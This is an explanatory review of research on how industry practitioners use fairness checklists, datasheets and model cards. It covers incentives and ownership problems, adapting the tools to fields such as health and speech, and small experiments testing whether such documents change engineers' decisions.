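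Practitioners mentioned incentives most often. Documentation didn't count towards promotion, and engineers saw it as time away from building things. A participant who led documentation work at a large company said that practitioners got very little out of the documents they wrote because they already knew the information. One of Heger and colleagues' participants said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The creator of a dataset does the work, but most of the benefit goes to a stranger who may start using the dataset a year later, so if documentation depends on individual goodwill, there will probably be too little of it.

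Startups have the same problem at the level of the whole company. The chief technology officer of one startup couldn't justify hiring a risk manager, because the board would rather have another data scientist or more features. Some consultants' clients told them outright not to prioritise documentation.

Writing documentation also takes longer than it looks. One data scientist had to write new code for every figure in a document and ask several people about a single feature of the data. Engineers found it hard to switch between programming and prose, and managers often set no time aside for writing. Participants disagreed on how much to write. Too little hides a model's limitations, and too much becomes what one participant called "a wall of documentation" that nobody will read.

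Ownership of a model gets harder to establish over time because people change teams or leave, taking what they know about the model with them. One participant described a model that had changed many times within a few months before its owner left the company. Large companies had this problem with many models, because they were trying to document older ones long after the people who built them had moved on.

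Some participants got around these obstacles by making a document a condition of the review before launch, listing it among the project's deliverables, or scheduling it as a team task. Chang and Custis call these practices "forcing functions". These practices address both time and incentives, since a manager who schedules a task has to allow time for it. One engineer who worked this way said that finishing the task was a reward in itself.

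A rule can ensure that documentation exists but not that it is good. One participant described a more promising arrangement, in which analysts wrote the requirements, developers worked from them and testers checked the result. If an analyst wrote poor requirements, the next person couldn't do their job and would complain. Dataset creators rarely get such complaints, because the people who use the data may work at another company. Chang and Custis report these ideas as participants' advice and had not yet tested them.

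### What has changed since then

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the best overview of later research. It reviews 161 empirical studies that involved industry practitioners and were published up to August 2025. The number of studies grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. The review covers responsible AI in general, including privacy and explainability, so only part of it concerns fairness checklists or datasheets.

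Nearly all of this research consists of asking people questions. 106 of the studies used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined these methods. Only three report observing and questioning people as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues report clear growth in awareness of fairness and similar concerns. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of these concerns as relevant to their work. In more recent studies, participants can usually explain why they matter, even if they have no formal responsibility for them. The most convincing example is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A change in who volunteered can't explain this result. More respondents also called fairness important in a 2024 survey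 by Oldfield and colleagues than in one from 2019, but this evidence is weaker because the two surveys drew on different samples.

Documentation seems to have become more common too. Early studies often found that teams had none, whereas later ones describe specialists who document a system's goals, test results and failures in a standard way. Some companies keep databases of problems that users have reported. Researchers also once had to introduce participants to the tools they wanted to discuss, and many participants had never heard of them. In later studies, practitioners often already use such tools, including datasheets and model cards.

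The most encouraging detail is that documentation now counts toward some practitioners' performance goals. Participants in 2020 had asked for fairness to be included in KPIs, which made sense given how often incentives came up. However, Deng and colleagues cite only two studies for this change. The documents in question also concern the continuous evaluation of models, so it doesn't follow that anyone is rewarded for writing a good datasheet.

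More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Specialists have to work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set, which often leaves time only for superficial checks. They may take on tasks well outside their own jobs to keep the work going, and some burn out. Managers resist checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find all of this harder than large companies do, because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

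Documentation has similar problems. Teams within a company follow different standards, and it isn't always clear who is responsible for the documents. Models change faster than people can update the descriptions. Practitioners in several studies feared that the work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, as participants had feared in 2020.

This work can grow and still be a low priority if it starts from almost nothing. The figure of 120 counts papers rather than companies and covers the whole period, so it can't show whether things are getting better or worse. It may also overstate the problem, because interviewers tend to ask about difficulties and few employees anywhere say they have all the time and money they need. More resources might not be enough, since a separate count also found more than 120 papers reporting that even the people responsible for this work often lack the necessary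 expertise or training.

### A study that didn't advertise for people interested in fairness

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) tried to avoid this problem by inviting people with experience of AI projects without mentioning fairness. The 26 people they interviewed had about four and a half years of experience on average, and most worked in teams of 4 to 12. Their projects were in 23 countries, including Ecuador, Pakistan, Algeria and Sri Lanka, so the group was far less Western than usual.

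Eleven participants said that their teams recorded fairness requirements, the conditions a system has to meet to treat people fairly, on shared platforms such as Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Ten said that there was no official documentation. The count of eleven may be too high, because one of the people quoted as an example described a page that listed the documentation for the company's AI products, which may not have covered fairness.

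A sample of 26 is too small to show how common documentation is. Even if it had been random, the share of practitioners with no official documentation could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 57%. It wasn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model trained on a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The invented skin-lesion model would pass that test easily, despite its many errors on dark skin. Another participant gave as an example of a fairness requirement that a model should predict traffic consistently on all types of road. This is a sensible goal, but it concerns roads rather than groups of people. A record of "fairness requirements" may therefore contain little about fairness in the usual sense.

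When participants were unfamiliar with the idea, the interviewers explained it with an example, and participants then gave richer answers. This was reasonable, but some of the later answers reflect what people had learned a few minutes earlier. Boufaied and colleagues also found that fairness often ranked below model performance, deadlines and missing features. The invitations hadn't mentioned fairness, so this complaint probably doesn't come only from frustrated advocates.

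### How much of the reported progress is real

There are reasonably good grounds for optimism. Companies now employ people whose job titles include AI ethics or responsible AI, and paying their salaries is stronger evidence of commitment than stating good intentions. Vaast's participants saw attitudes change over three years. Practitioners in recent studies can describe how they use particular tools, which most could not do in 2019. Expected regulation is a plausible cause, since Deng and colleagues report that even the prospect of a law can lead a company to write policies and hire staff.

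The findings are limited because they come from volunteers describing their own practice, mostly at Western firms. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. As companies create specialist jobs, researchers interview the specialists, who are likely to say that documentation happens because producing it is their job. Employees of a company with a published policy also know what they are supposed to say. Most of the studies are about older kinds of machine learning that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues doubt that the findings automatically carry over to generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

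The research community is also fairly small. The review's nine authors have all published studies of the kind it covers, five of them work at Microsoft Research, and two are Wallach and Wortman Vaughan again. Some of the agreement between studies may therefore come from researchers with similar contacts asking similar questions. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the review openly reports failures.

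Awareness and specialist jobs have probably grown, at least in large Western companies. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary teams now routinely use checklists or datasheets. The claim that this work gets low priority looks more solid, because advocates, documentation specialists and people who answered an invitation that didn't mention fairness all make it. People generally like to make their own work sound good, so an admission of leaving half a form blank is easier to believe than a report that the new process is going well.

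### Which steps practitioners can report on

Self-report is most useful for the first of the five steps between a template and a reduction in harm, which is whether a team uses the tool. Practitioners usually know whether their team has a checklist, and if nobody opens it, they can explain why. A count of published documents can't reveal those reasons. Practitioners can't tell how common this is elsewhere, and a survey could measure that only if its sample were roughly representative.

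Self-reports are a poor guide to how well teams fill in the documents. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study often considered their existing notes good enough, at least for themselves. The researchers learned how brief the datasheet answers were by reading the datasheets. From interviews alone, they might have learned only that everyone found the exercise useful and rather long.

Some practitioners report that few people read the documentation closely. One of Heger and colleagues' participants said that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask their questions. A participant in Chang and Custis's study said that most clients would rather call for help than read the documents. But writers often don't know who has read their work, and neither study set out to interview readers.

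Practitioners can also describe times when they acted on what they knew about a dataset, like the team that began recording where its data came from. But someone who tests a model on dark skin after reading a warning might have run the same test anyway, and may not know whether they would have.

Interviews and surveys can't show whether checklists and datasheets reduce harm. Researchers rarely interview the people a system treats badly, and the team that built it may know no more than the researchers do. Most of the product teams in Madaio and colleagues' study didn't monitor fairness after launch, so even an honest participant couldn't have said whether harm had gone down.

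## Adapting a general checklist or datasheet to a specific use case

Madaio and colleagues wrote the Microsoft checklist for any kind of AI system, so it has no items about hospital records, regional accents or music. In the introduction, they tell teams to adapt it. Researchers call this contextualising, which means changing a general-purpose tool to fit one team's use case, field and way of working. People who design such tools often recommend it but rarely explain how to do it or who should do it.

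### Thirteen practitioners adapt the Microsoft checklist

For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, mostly large technology companies, to find out what adapting a checklist involves. The participants included data scientists, product and program managers, a designer, a sales specialist and a policy adviser. In interviews of about an hour, they described a recent project and changed the Microsoft checklist to suit their work while thinking aloud. They also drew storyboards of how they had adapted a checklist or would adapt one in future, and commented on other participants' storyboards.

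A data science manager who worked on health projects described taking a checklist "off the shelf" and adding concerns from the field, such as the US law on medical privacy. The team did this in the half-day meeting that opened a project, or in a separate meeting soon afterwards. Other participants wanted to change the checklist's structure. One product manager wondered whether a team could skip phases that didn't apply to it. The policy adviser wanted to group the items by theme instead of by the six phases, for example by putting everything about affected groups together. That would partly undo the design practitioners asked for in 2020, which tied items to the points where work already stops.

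Participants mostly expected product and project managers to do the adapting, because managers already handle legal and compliance requirements. The managers would need data scientists to tell them which items applied. Far fewer participants mentioned experts from outside the team, although one data scientist in healthcare wanted to involve clinicians, nurses and the person who does the billing.

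The team then has to fit the adapted checklist into its existing reviews. The policy adviser was inclined to add fairness questions to the privacy review, since colleagues were tired of reviews and the two topics overlap. This would probably meet less resistance than a new review, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could be absorbed into privacy. The topics overlap only partly. A privacy reviewer would have no reason to object to a dataset that has valid consent for every photograph but contains hardly any dark-skinned people.

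Participants also wanted the checklist inside the software they use to build and release products. A solutions architect said that clients like templates they can attach to a method they already follow. But many organisations use proprietary software that is hard to extend, so teams have to improvise. Project software also tends to mark a task as finished once somebody closes it, but a team may need to return to a fairness question several times.

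Turning a question into a task was harder still. One item in the Microsoft checklist is about whom the system will give power to or take power from. The policy adviser loved this question but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Suppose a clinic wants a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that it can double-book their slots. The model would give power to the clinic and take it from patients who arrive on time to find someone else booked into their slot. A usable task would be for a data scientist to compare, before the trial begins, how often the model wrongly predicts a missed appointment for patients from richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Writing that task requires knowing how clinics book patients as well as how to test a model.

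Finally, somebody has to decide which items a team must do immediately and which can wait. The policy adviser wanted guidance on this. Many participants were unsure how to set these priorities because their organisations hadn't made clear who had the power to do so.

### A shared language, and no clear owner

Participants thought that adapting the checklist together would be useful in itself. Colleagues come to a project with very different knowledge of fairness, and deciding which items to keep gives them a reason to discuss what the project needs. The data science manager gave the example of someone objecting, late in a project, that a model includes race or gender. The manager's team could point to the earlier discussion where it decided to include them because it otherwise couldn't measure whether effects differed between groups. The solutions architect thought the main result of a checklist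 was the awareness people kept after working through it a few times.

This resembles the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would prompt. It's plausible, and the example about race and gender comes from real projects. But Madaio and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone understood fairness better afterwards. They also recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, whose readers are more likely than most to enjoy such a discussion.

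Nearly all participants described confusion or disagreement about who should be responsible. The solutions architect called creating the template "a gray zone" and said that a template without an owner doesn't improve. A product manager wanted a trained adviser to read each completed checklist and judge whether the team had done the work properly. The manager also didn't know who had the final authority to decide whether a system should go ahead.

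The data science manager worried that if a compliance officer made every project complete a checklist, people would do it "as busywork". The manager preferred to give data scientists questions that would force a conversation with decision-makers. A team could reconcile these two views by writing its own version of the questions and having someone outside the team judge the answers. The company would still have to be willing to let that person delay a product, and the manager admitted to not knowing how to get companies to take part in good faith.

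Letting teams adapt a checklist also creates a conflict of interest, because the team choosing which items to delete is the one whose launch those items might delay. Madaio and colleagues raise the related question of how far a team can change a tool before it stops reflecting its designers' values, but they leave it for future research.

Ownership is even less clear when a team builds on a model that another company trained. The define phase of the Microsoft checklist covers the choice of datasets, but a team that adapts a large language model didn't choose most of the data and often can't find out what it was. The team must decide whether to skip those items, answer them only for the data it added, or press the supplier for answers. Madaio and colleagues expected such models to make adaptation much more common.

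### What the study shows about use

Three of the 13 participants had used the Microsoft checklist, and the data science manager had used Deon. Two others had used checklists unrelated to fairness, for sales and for designing clients' systems. The remaining seven had used none. So nine of the 13 were largely imagining how they would adapt a fairness checklist.

Their answers still have some value, because a practitioner who has never used a fairness checklist can know which software the company runs and who signs off a launch. They are much less reliable about how long the work would take, or whether anyone would keep doing it under a deadline. All the quotations about turning items into tasks come from the policy adviser, who hadn't used any checklist. The most detailed account of real use comes from the data science manager and concerns Deon. The product manager who wanted a trained adviser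 was one of the three who had used the Microsoft checklist, but even they said it would be helpful if every project completed it, which suggests that this wasn't yet routine.

Deng and colleagues' 2026 review cites the study as evidence of wider adoption, saying that practitioners "actively customized checklist items" and integrated them into their work, a notable shift from earlier findings. This overstates the study's findings, because most participants customised the checklist only after an interviewer asked them to. The comparison with 2020 is also unfair, since the Microsoft checklist was still being designed then and nobody could have been using it. The interviews are also older than the publication date suggests, since the journal received the paper in January 2023.

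The study shows that a few practitioners had used fairness or ethics checklists in their work, and that at least one team changed its list for each project. To support its broader claim that such tools have spread, the review also cites other evidence, such as practitioners who said Google's People + AI Guidebook, a set of design guidelines, had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked.

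### Choosing groups, measures and data for one product

A team that keeps every item of the Microsoft checklist still has to choose which groups to compare, how to measure the system's performance for each, and what data to use. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies made these choices. The researchers interviewed a manager or another member of each team, then held two 90-minute workshops with each of seven teams to plan a test that would report results separately for each group. They encouraged the teams to continue planning during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none did.

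Some teams could use a standard measure, such as the share of words a speech recognition system gets wrong, but most had no obvious one. A team working on text prediction normally counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but a manager there pointed out that use isn't the same as success. Two groups might accept suggestions equally often while one sees far more insulting ones. The team invented new measures of quality and of how catastrophic the failures were.

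Choosing a measure could also reveal a disagreement about what the product was for. One team was building a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer services. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted a strict model, while the business side didn't want to label almost every client a fraudster. One participant said the disagreement nearly became "a literal fight". The team gave in to the business side because the money-transfer companies were its customers. A more lenient model may well have suited honest people sending money too, but nobody consulted them. False alarms could also fall mainly on one group, such as migrants sending money home, and the total number wouldn't show this.

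Most teams wanted to choose groups by talking to people whom the system might treat badly, or to experts who knew those people's circumstances. In practice, they usually spoke only to customers and users, and often only to get feedback on a product they had already built. When they had no other sources, they suggested relying on their colleagues' experiences. One participant pointed out that a team doing this might look only for the harms its own members could think of.

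Teams also had trouble getting data. To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to which group, but company privacy rules often restricted collecting this information. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their demographic details along with samples of their writing. This would follow the rules and produce some data, but one participant said it would cover only "people who type like us", and another team noted that the samples would be mostly in English.

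### How priorities leave people out

Every team listed more groups than it could test at once. Workshop participants reached little agreement on which to test first, and each method they suggested for deciding tends to favour people who are already well served.

One suggestion was to multiply the severity of a harm by the number of people affected, but this favours large groups. On a severity scale of 1 to 10, a minor annoyance rated 1 that affects a million people scores 1,000,000, while a serious failure rated 9 that affects 50,000 people scores 450,000, so the annoyance ranks higher. The severity ratings are also guesses, because most teams had no way of learning what the affected people had experienced.

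Other participants would start with whatever was easiest to fix. One team mentioned British English, which it could handle quickly, although British English speakers are unlikely to be among the people a language product serves worst. Some considered which failures might go viral or make headlines, and one participant ranked speakers of African American English above British speakers partly for this reason. Considering publicity can help a marginalised group in this way, but it does little for people whose complaints nobody shares.

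The most common influence was the market. Participants on almost every team said that their companies ranked markets in tiers to decide where to launch first. One manager described starting with English in the United States and Canada, then working through three tiers of other languages, ordered mostly by business opportunity. If fairness testing follows the same order, it reaches speakers of the lowest-tier languages last, and the team is likely to know least about them.

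By working through markets one at a time, a team could learn about each place properly before moving to the next. But the launches participants described didn't depend on fairness tests. One said that the company was "doing it all at once" and wanted to ship faster. Delaying a launch until the product has been tested can also do harm. The manager who described the tiers pointed out that if a product makes people more productive, speakers of a third-tier language who get it two years late fall further behind. A company can avoid choosing between an untested launch and a late one only by spending more on testing in small markets than their revenue would justify, and a product team can't usually make that decision.

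Teams that asked for money to test whether a product was harming people were often stuck, because managers wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for the test that could provide it.

Madaio and colleagues ran these workshops themselves and didn't check whether the teams later carried out their plans. Six of the seven teams worked on language products, so markets and languages may have mattered more to them than they would to a team building a medical device. The participants had also volunteered, and teams with no interest in fairness would probably give even more weight to customers and revenue.

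### Checklists and datasheets made for one field

Some designers have tried to save teams part of this work by making tools for a single field. In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet for health data, where the general questions can fall short. They interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, lawyers and machine learning researchers, and tried the result on three public datasets, one each of hospital records, clinical trial data and smartphone measurements.

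The experts worried particularly about who had been eligible to be in a dataset. Clinical trials have entry rules, and some hospitals see only referred patients. A general datasheet might record the share of women in the data without showing that an entry rule had kept many women out. Labels raised a similar problem, because "heart attack" may mean a certain blood test result in one dataset and a set of symptoms in another. One participant said that such definitions can exclude women and people from ethnic minorities. A column called "sex" can also mean either sex at birth or the gender a patient reported.

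Machine learning researchers mainly asked about the composition of the data and changes between versions, whereas clinicians asked about entry rules, collection sites and the calibration of devices. This is a good reason to involve both when adapting a datasheet, since a team of engineers working alone might miss the clinicians' questions. Better questions didn't solve the problem of incentives, though, and many participants said that dataset creators still get too little credit for their work.

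*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) adds 28 questions to the original datasheet. Dataset creators report how many hours of speech come from people with each accent, dialect or speech impairment, and whether speakers switch between languages. They also describe the transcribers' training and how well they knew the dialects in the recordings. A speech recogniser learns from the transcripts, so if transcribers keep mishearing speakers of African American English, it will learn their mistakes. A test against the same transcripts may also count a correct answer as an error.

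Another question is about background noise. Poorer neighbourhoods tend to be noisier, so a creator who removes noisy recordings as routine cleaning may remove many of the poorer speakers. A further question is whether creators have removed personal information from the sound recordings as well as the transcripts, since many delete a name from the text and leave it audible in the recording. Someone who had only the general datasheet could easily overlook both points.

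Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues based their questions on a review of 178 studies and 220 speech datasets, and on their own expertise. This let them cover a wide range of known problems. But they didn't recruit any practitioners, so they couldn't find out, as the interviews for the health datasheet could, which questions practitioners would find confusing or impossible to answer. They provide completed examples for common datasets, which are useful for anyone starting out but aren't evidence that other teams have adopted the form.

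According to Madaio and colleagues, researchers at Spotify developed and used a checklist to address algorithmic bias in music recommendation. A recommender has to be fair to musicians as well as listeners, which a team can easily miss if its questions were written for a system that accepts or rejects applicants. If the recommender learns from plays, it can also reinforce its own choices, because musicians it seldom recommends get fewer plays and it then recommends them even less. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners working on recommenders need tools that deal with both exposure and these feedback loops.

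Spotify's researchers made the checklist for their own company and could ask colleagues how its products worked, so the checklist was more likely to fit those products. Their use of it shows little about whether another company could adopt it. Spotify had similar trouble with general fairness software. Its paper *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* reports that researchers and product teams tested which fairness toolkits could work with the company's recommenders, and found that making them effective took continued effort.

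### A tool anyone can adopt, or one that fits

Deng and colleagues found that more than 100 of the 161 studies they reviewed described tools, policies or guidelines for responsible AI as too abstract for real projects. The complaint appears in early studies and in those from 2024 and 2025. Only 19 studies proposed a tool for a particular application, field or stage of development, and the list repeats one reference, so the true number may be 18. Most of these tools were for stages of development, and few were for specific fields.

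The gap between the two figures probably exaggerates the shortage. The review covers only studies that involved practitioners, so it would leave out a tool like the speech datasheet, whose designers worked from published research. The larger figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who tell an interviewer that a checklist is too general might not complete a more specific one. Practitioners who lack the time or a manager's support to complete a general checklist will still lack them when the questions are about dialects or clinical trials.

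With a general tool, people who change teams already know the form, reviewers can compare documents from different projects, and one group can maintain the form for everybody. The tool may also prompt a team to consider harms that people in its field don't usually discuss. But each team has to adapt the tool itself, often without the necessary expertise. With a tool made for one field, experts do much of that work once for many teams. Someone has to pay those experts and keep the tool up to date, though, and it still won't cover every product. For example, a speech datasheet doesn't help a team decide how its voice assistant should treat children.

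Adding questions also makes a form longer. The 28 speech questions come on top of about 50 in the original datasheet, and several have more than one part. Most answers in Heger and colleagues' study were brief even with the general questions alone. Teams can keep the form short by deleting questions that don't apply to them, but this can cause problems later.

Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams lose relevant questions when they copied finished Data Cards. The earlier team had sensibly deleted sections that didn't apply to its own data, but the next team could need those sections and couldn't recover them from the copy. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that reused a card for a dataset it believed was similar, and the missing sections turned out to be highly relevant. If a team leaves a question blank, the next author and the reader can see that something is missing, but if it deletes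 the question, they have no reason to notice. Teams also reworded questions, and updating the copies to match changes in the official template took a lot of work.

A sensible compromise is to keep a common core and add questions for each field. The speech datasheet works this way, and Google's designers kept a shared template and put most questions about particular types of data into separate blocks that teams could attach. A participant in the workshops on fairness testing wanted something similar for choosing groups. The company would provide one list for all its products, and each team would set its own priorities but be required to at least consider every group on the list.

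The same rule could apply to checklists and datasheets. Teams could add questions, but instead of deleting one, they would mark it as not applicable and give a reason. This would take a sentence or two per question and keep the original wording for whoever copies the document next. It would also make it harder for a team to quietly drop an item that might delay its launch, if someone outside the team reads the reasons and can reject them.

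## Experiments on whether the documents change decisions

Even a datasheet that suits its field perfectly may not change which data its readers choose or what they build. Testing whether a document changes these decisions requires an experiment in which only some people get it. Such experiments are rare, and the one that tests datasheets most directly had 23 participants.

### Boyd's test of a datasheet

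In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan an ethically dubious project. A national chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces in its stores, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd recruited the participants through a meetup group, referrals and online forums, and paid them $40 each. Eight were students and twelve were working in the field. Participants' experience ranged from about a month to 15 years.

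Everyone received a description of the job and 171 photographs of faces. Boyd presented the photographs as a random sample from a larger dataset, but had picked them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. A model trained on such data would probably work less well for women and people who aren't white. The job had other built-in problems. For example, the shoppers hadn't agreed to face recognition, and a system that flags suspicious behaviour may penalise people for crimes they haven't committed.

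Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. Boyd wrote it by answering Gebru and colleagues' questions, using the real dataset's documentation and some invented details. In the answers, Boyd acknowledged that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured hadn't necessarily consented to publication.

Participants had to decide whether and how to use the data. They worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their screens. In the interview afterward, Boyd asked about their plan, then its limitations, and only at the end about ethical or legal issues. This order let Boyd distinguish people who raised a problem on their own from those who needed a hint.

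Ten of the 11 participants who had the datasheet read at least part of it, although Boyd had worried that they would ignore it. Three of them complained about its length and closed it, then came back when they had questions about the data.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
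| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

In the group given a datasheet, the one person who never raised an issue was the only one who didn't read the datasheet. Of the seven who raised an issue while working, four were reading the datasheet at the time, and three were looking at the photographs or the job description, which everyone had. In the group without a datasheet, four people noticed an issue in those materials. The datasheet therefore seems to account for the difference between the groups, although some of the four who were reading it might have noticed a problem a few minutes later anyway.

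For example, one participant joked through the early answers, including the one on confidentiality, and said several times that they didn't care. But when they read that no one had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, they said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

### How much 23 people can show

Chance could easily have produced the difference between seven out of 11 and four out of 12. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, assumes that the datasheet had no effect. Under that assumption, the 11 people who raised an issue would have done so in either group, and random assignment alone would determine how many of them received a datasheet.

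There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 people out of 23. In 203,413 of them, the datasheet group includes at least seven of the 11 people who raised an issue. The test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as improbable, because a datasheet might have distracted people from ethics. Here that means a datasheet group with three or fewer of those people, which happens in another 94,513 cases. The probability is therefore:

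(203,413 + 94,513) / 1,352,078 ≈ 0.22

If datasheets had no effect, about 22% of experiments like this one would produce a result at least this extreme. Researchers usually treat an effect as established only when that figure is below 5%.

The experiment was too small to show whether datasheets work. A rise from 33% to 64% would be a large benefit, but an experiment would need 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. With 23 people, the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. Boyd published the experiment again in 2021 under a title stating that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical issues, a plausible claim that these numbers don't establish.

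The effect on fairness in particular may be smaller than the totals suggest, because the totals also include privacy and other concerns. According to a table in the dissertation, five people with a datasheet and four without one raised biased training data before the interview. These figures are uncertain, because the table's counts add up to 17 people who raised this issue at some point, while the text gives 15. If they are roughly right, much of the datasheet's apparent effect was on other issues. Two of the four people who noticed their first issue in the datasheet were reacting to the answer about consent. This makes sense, because anyone who opened the photographs could see that they were mostly of white men, but not whether the people in them had agreed to their use.

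People who know to look for skew in a dataset can still miss it, even when it is visible. One participant without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project on bias in face recognition within 90 seconds, but then opened the photographs and judged them "almost uniformly distributed", an error that one sentence in the datasheet would have corrected.

Boyd also points out that both groups may have noticed problems equally often, and that people without a datasheet may not have mentioned them because they thought them irrelevant to the task. If so, the datasheet worked by signaling that ethics was part of the job. That would still be useful, since colleagues can't respond to a concern that nobody mentions.

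Boyd ran the sessions and decided which remarks counted as raising an issue, knowing which participants had a datasheet. Some remarks were hard to classify. Calling face recognition "scary" counted, but describing a troubling use of it without objecting did not. The doubtful cases didn't affect the totals, because every participant who made such a remark later raised an issue clearly.

The sessions took place in July 2020, during widespread protests about race and policing after the killing of George Floyd. Both groups were following the same news, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have made everyone quicker to think about race. At a quieter time, a datasheet might matter more because fewer people would think of the problem unaided, or less because readers might pass over the same sentence.

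The datasheet was also better than many that practitioners would receive. Boyd had created the skew and so knew to report it, whereas the practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study mostly gave brief answers about their own data. Testing how people react to an honest datasheet is a fair way to start, but the results probably overstate how well datasheets written under deadline work.

### Noticing a problem and fixing it

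The experiment provides much less evidence about decisions, because participants made few while working and some offered a plan for dealing with a problem only when the interviewer asked.

Four participants suggested replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing more about the data may have given them the confidence to reject it. A split of four to none, taken alone, would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But participants made many kinds of suggestion, and Boyd picked this one out afterwards. With that many to compare, at least one is likely to look uneven by chance. Ethics also wasn't the only reason to want different data. Several participants worried that tidy portraits from the web would look nothing like footage from a shop's security cameras. One participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

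Participants who thought the data was unbalanced disagreed about how to balance it. Some wanted equal numbers from every group, and others wanted to match the shops' customers or the US population. One suggested matching the population of criminals, despite having said that police data on repeat offenders would be biased. Only two proposed choosing images so that the model would be about equally accurate for each group.

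Their methods varied just as much. One participant planned to darken the skin in existing photographs automatically. Another considered this but dropped the idea after realising that faces differ in more than colour. The second participant had learned about the skew from a datasheet, but couldn't learn from it how to fix the problem.

### Prompts inside the coding notebook

All 12 participants without a datasheet named an ethical issue by the end of the interview, but eight did so only after Boyd had started asking questions. This is mildly encouraging for checklists, which also work by asking questions. But Boyd warns that people who hear the same question at every meeting may get used to answering no, and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

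Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested prompts that appear while people are writing code. Their tool, DocML, works inside JupyterLab, a program where data scientists write notebooks, documents that combine code, results and notes. DocML adds a panel that lists the sections of a model card, including one on ethical considerations. Hovering over a section's title shows a short explanation, and links lead to good examples. Before the user exports the card, DocML flags any sections still empty.

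Sixteen people who had shared at least one model took part, and the researchers randomly gave half of them DocML. Both groups learned about model cards beforehand. Everyone then received a notebook and a model card that lacked several sections and contradicted the notebook in three places. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card. They then had about 20 more minutes to build a new model and update the card to match.

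Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Fisher's test gives p = 0.2, so chance is again a reasonable explanation. Because of a technical fault, one of the three could use DocML only at the end of the session, so the tool may not have prompted that person's answer. Two of the three wrote that the model used race and ethnicity. The third also described how the model might affect two particular groups, which would be more helpful to someone deciding whether to use it.

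DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. Each card had three errors, so each group had 24 chances to correct one. The group with DocML corrected nine, and the other group corrected ten. The panel seems to have drawn attention to topics that people usually skip, but it didn't help them notice errors in existing sections.

Bhat and colleagues would have preferred to watch people use DocML at work over a longer period, but they considered this infeasible because so few teams used model cards. Their experiment examined what people wrote about models, not datasets, and no participant had to decide whether a model was fit to release. Still, it supports putting the questions where people are already working, an approach that could also apply to datasheets.

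### Software that gives a score

Fairness toolkits are a useful comparison because they give the user numbers, while a checklist or datasheet mostly leaves the user to think. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), 30 practitioners planned a model to predict which hospital patients would need readmission within 30 days. Twenty already had experience with one of two popular toolkits, FairLearn and AIF360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then planned a similar model to predict how much people would use medical services.

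Before the tutorial, these ten newcomers didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether their models' outputs might be unfair, weighed different fairness measures against accuracy, and looked for ways to reduce the gaps. One said that seeing the toolkit at work made them realise bias could come from places other than the dataset.

But 12 of the 30 participants ran every fairness measure the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant, and approved a model if it met thresholds that they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of them were newcomers, four were among the nine participants with moderate experience, and only two were among the 11 most experienced. The researchers also saw no sign that toolkits made people more or less likely to consider harms that the software doesn't measure, such as the possibility that a hospital shouldn't be making these predictions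 at all.

Discussing fairness with others seems to have mattered more than the choice of software. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose measures to suit the use case. Half of those who had learned about the measures mainly from code looked at every measure without thinking about what it meant. Participants weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and people who seek out such conversations may be more thoughtful to begin with.

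The comparison of newcomers before and after the tutorial has a similar weakness. Every newcomer took the tutorial and also answered questions about harm in a long interview, so it is hard to know which changed their behaviour. Some credited the discussion more than the toolkit. Balayn and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and call for quantitative tests of their findings.

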